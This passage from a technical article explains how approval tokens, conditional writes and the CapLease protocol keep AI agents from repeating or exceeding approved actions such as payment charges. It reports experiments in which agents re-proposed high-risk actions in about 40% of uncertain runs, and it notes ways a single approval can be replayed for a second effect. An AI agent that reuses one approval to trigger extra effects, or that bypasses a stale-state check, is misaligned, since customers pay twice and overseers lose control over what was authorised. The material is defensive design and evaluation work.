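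Terraform also checks whether a saved plan is out of date. Each version of Terraform's record has a serial number, and Terraform refuses the plan if the number has changed, according to a reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* points out that the record may change without any meaningful change to the resources, so the check can be too strict. It can also miss a change that somebody makes to a server by hand, because Terraform's record and its serial number stay the same.

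With conditional writes, which Kubernetes supports, the service itself detects such changes. If the object's version has changed since the preview, the server returns a 409 conflict. The harness should then run a new preview and, if the planned effects have changed, get a new approval. If it just resent the old request with the new version number, it would defeat the check.

A conditional write protects one object at a time. Kubernetes can't update several objects in one transaction, so a client sends separate requests. Even if each request matches its preview, the run could still stop halfway. A new charge also has no earlier version to check, so the payment service would need to offer a different condition, such as "charge only if this invoice is still unpaid".

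An approval can include similar conditions. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a design in which the model can only propose actions, and a separate program needs a signed token to carry them out. The token contains a hash of the exact action, a hash of the data the decision relied on and an expiry time. If the amount changes to $1,250, the action no longer matches. If the hashed data included the customer's payments and a colleague has since charged the customer, the data no longer match. The harness then has to run a new preview, fall back to a safer action or ask a person.

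*AgentCap* (2026) describes a token that names the agent, the action and the resource, and limits the number of calls. A gateway checks these details and how many calls are left before executing the action. The token has no separate field for the action's other arguments, so to prevent an amount from being changed from $1,200 to $1,250, a developer would have to include it in the action or resource.

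### How one approval can permit two charges

Limiting a token to one use does not necessarily limit the approval to one use. Suppose a manager approves the $1,200 charge and the harness receives a single-use token. The charge succeeds, but the response gets lost, so the agent proposes the charge again. The program that issues tokens matches the proposal to the manager's approval and issues a second token. The customer pays twice, even though each token was used only once.

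Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, call this semantic replay. Their system, CapLease, tracks how often the harness has used the approval itself. It describes an authorisation as

α = (σ, *e*, *b*),

where σ identifies the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the target, *e* is the particular confirmation that the user gave, and *b* is the number of executions it permits. For the charge, *b* = 1.

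CapLease handles the charge in three steps:

1. **Issue.** It creates a lasting record for this combination of action and confirmation. If the agent proposes the same charge again under the same confirmation, it gets the existing record instead of a new permission.
2. **Prepare.** Before the harness sends the charge, CapLease marks the permission as in use and derives an idempotency key from the record. If two workers try this at once, only one succeeds.
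3. **Commit.** When the payment service returns a receipt with the same key, CapLease marks the permission as used.

If the response gets lost, the record stays in the "prepared" state, and the harness resends the charge with its original key. The manager can revoke the approval only before the second step, because after that the charge may already have happened.

Xu and colleagues count how many permissions CapLease makes available (*N*ᵢ), how many it releases for execution (*N*ₐ) and how many effects occur (*N*ₑ). Their proof shows that

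*N*ₑ ≤ *N*ₐ ≤ *N*ᵢ ≤ *b*.

The first inequality holds only if the service honours the key. Otherwise CapLease can still limit the number of permissions, but resending the charge may debit the card twice.

An ordinary journal records what a run has done. CapLease also links those actions to a person's decision, so a restarted job or a sub-agent can't get a new permission from the same confirmation. But if the agent asks the manager again after a timeout and the manager clicks "approve" a second time, CapLease may treat the second click as permission for another charge. To prevent that, the harness has to recognise the repeated question and reuse the original confirmation. Showing the manager a preview with the existing charge would also help, unless the first request was still in progress.

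CapLease also has to recognise the same action when the agent writes it differently. Developers define rules for each tool that convert equivalent calls to a standard form. Xu and colleagues tested these rules on 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs with different effects. With the rules, CapLease failed to match 0.9% of the equivalent pairs, down from 13.9%, and it never matched two calls with different effects. But with only 324 such pairs, the true rate of false matches could plausibly be almost 1%. A false match could block a purchase that the customer wanted.

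### What the experiments measured

Xu and colleagues first tested how often agents propose an action again when its outcome is uncertain. They gave agents from three model families 282 high-risk actions, paired each action with each of four kinds of uncertainty, and ran every combination three times, for 10,152 runs in total.

| What made the outcome uncertain | Runs in which the agent proposed an equivalent action again |
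|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
| Delegation or restart | 24% |
| All runs | 39.8% |

The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the three model families. The 58% counts repeated proposals, which are not yet duplicate effects, so it can't be compared with LIMBO's 0.5% duplicate rate for frontier models after a lost acknowledgement. It shows that systems that issue approvals should be designed to handle repeated proposals.

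A comparison system with single-use tokens issued a new token for all 4,036 repeated proposals. CapLease issued none, and it still allowed every legitimate first action. These results mostly follow from how the two systems work, so they don't show how often deployed systems issue a second token. A version that kept the same records on a server, without sending the full authorisation to the agent's side, did just as well, so the protection comes from the lasting record rather than the token's format.

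In 12,000 further tests, Xu and colleagues stopped and restarted processes at twelve different points. CapLease caused no duplicate effects with a service that honoured keys, but duplicates occurred when they deliberately used a service that ignored them. The protocol took an average of 0.92 milliseconds per action. It depends heavily on tools being labelled correctly. When the researchers marked tools with side effects as read-only, unsafe actions got through in 97% of 9,584 security cases.

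None of these tests compared agents with and without a preview, so we can't use them to estimate how many duplicate or partial effects a preview would prevent. The published comparisons in LIMBO and UndoBench varied checks, keys, waits and journals. SagaLLM plans all its steps before it acts, but its evaluation did not count committed effects.

Blocking an unwanted action can also leave a task unfinished. In 100 tasks that included an attack, agents safely completed 9 without structured feedback on why the system had refused an action, 37 with that feedback, and 55 when they also used it to revise their plan. Most refusals during a licence renewal would have more ordinary causes than an attack, but the agent would still need to know the reason. For example, if CapLease refuses a second charge and the harness returns the first payment's number, the agent can go on to extend the licence.
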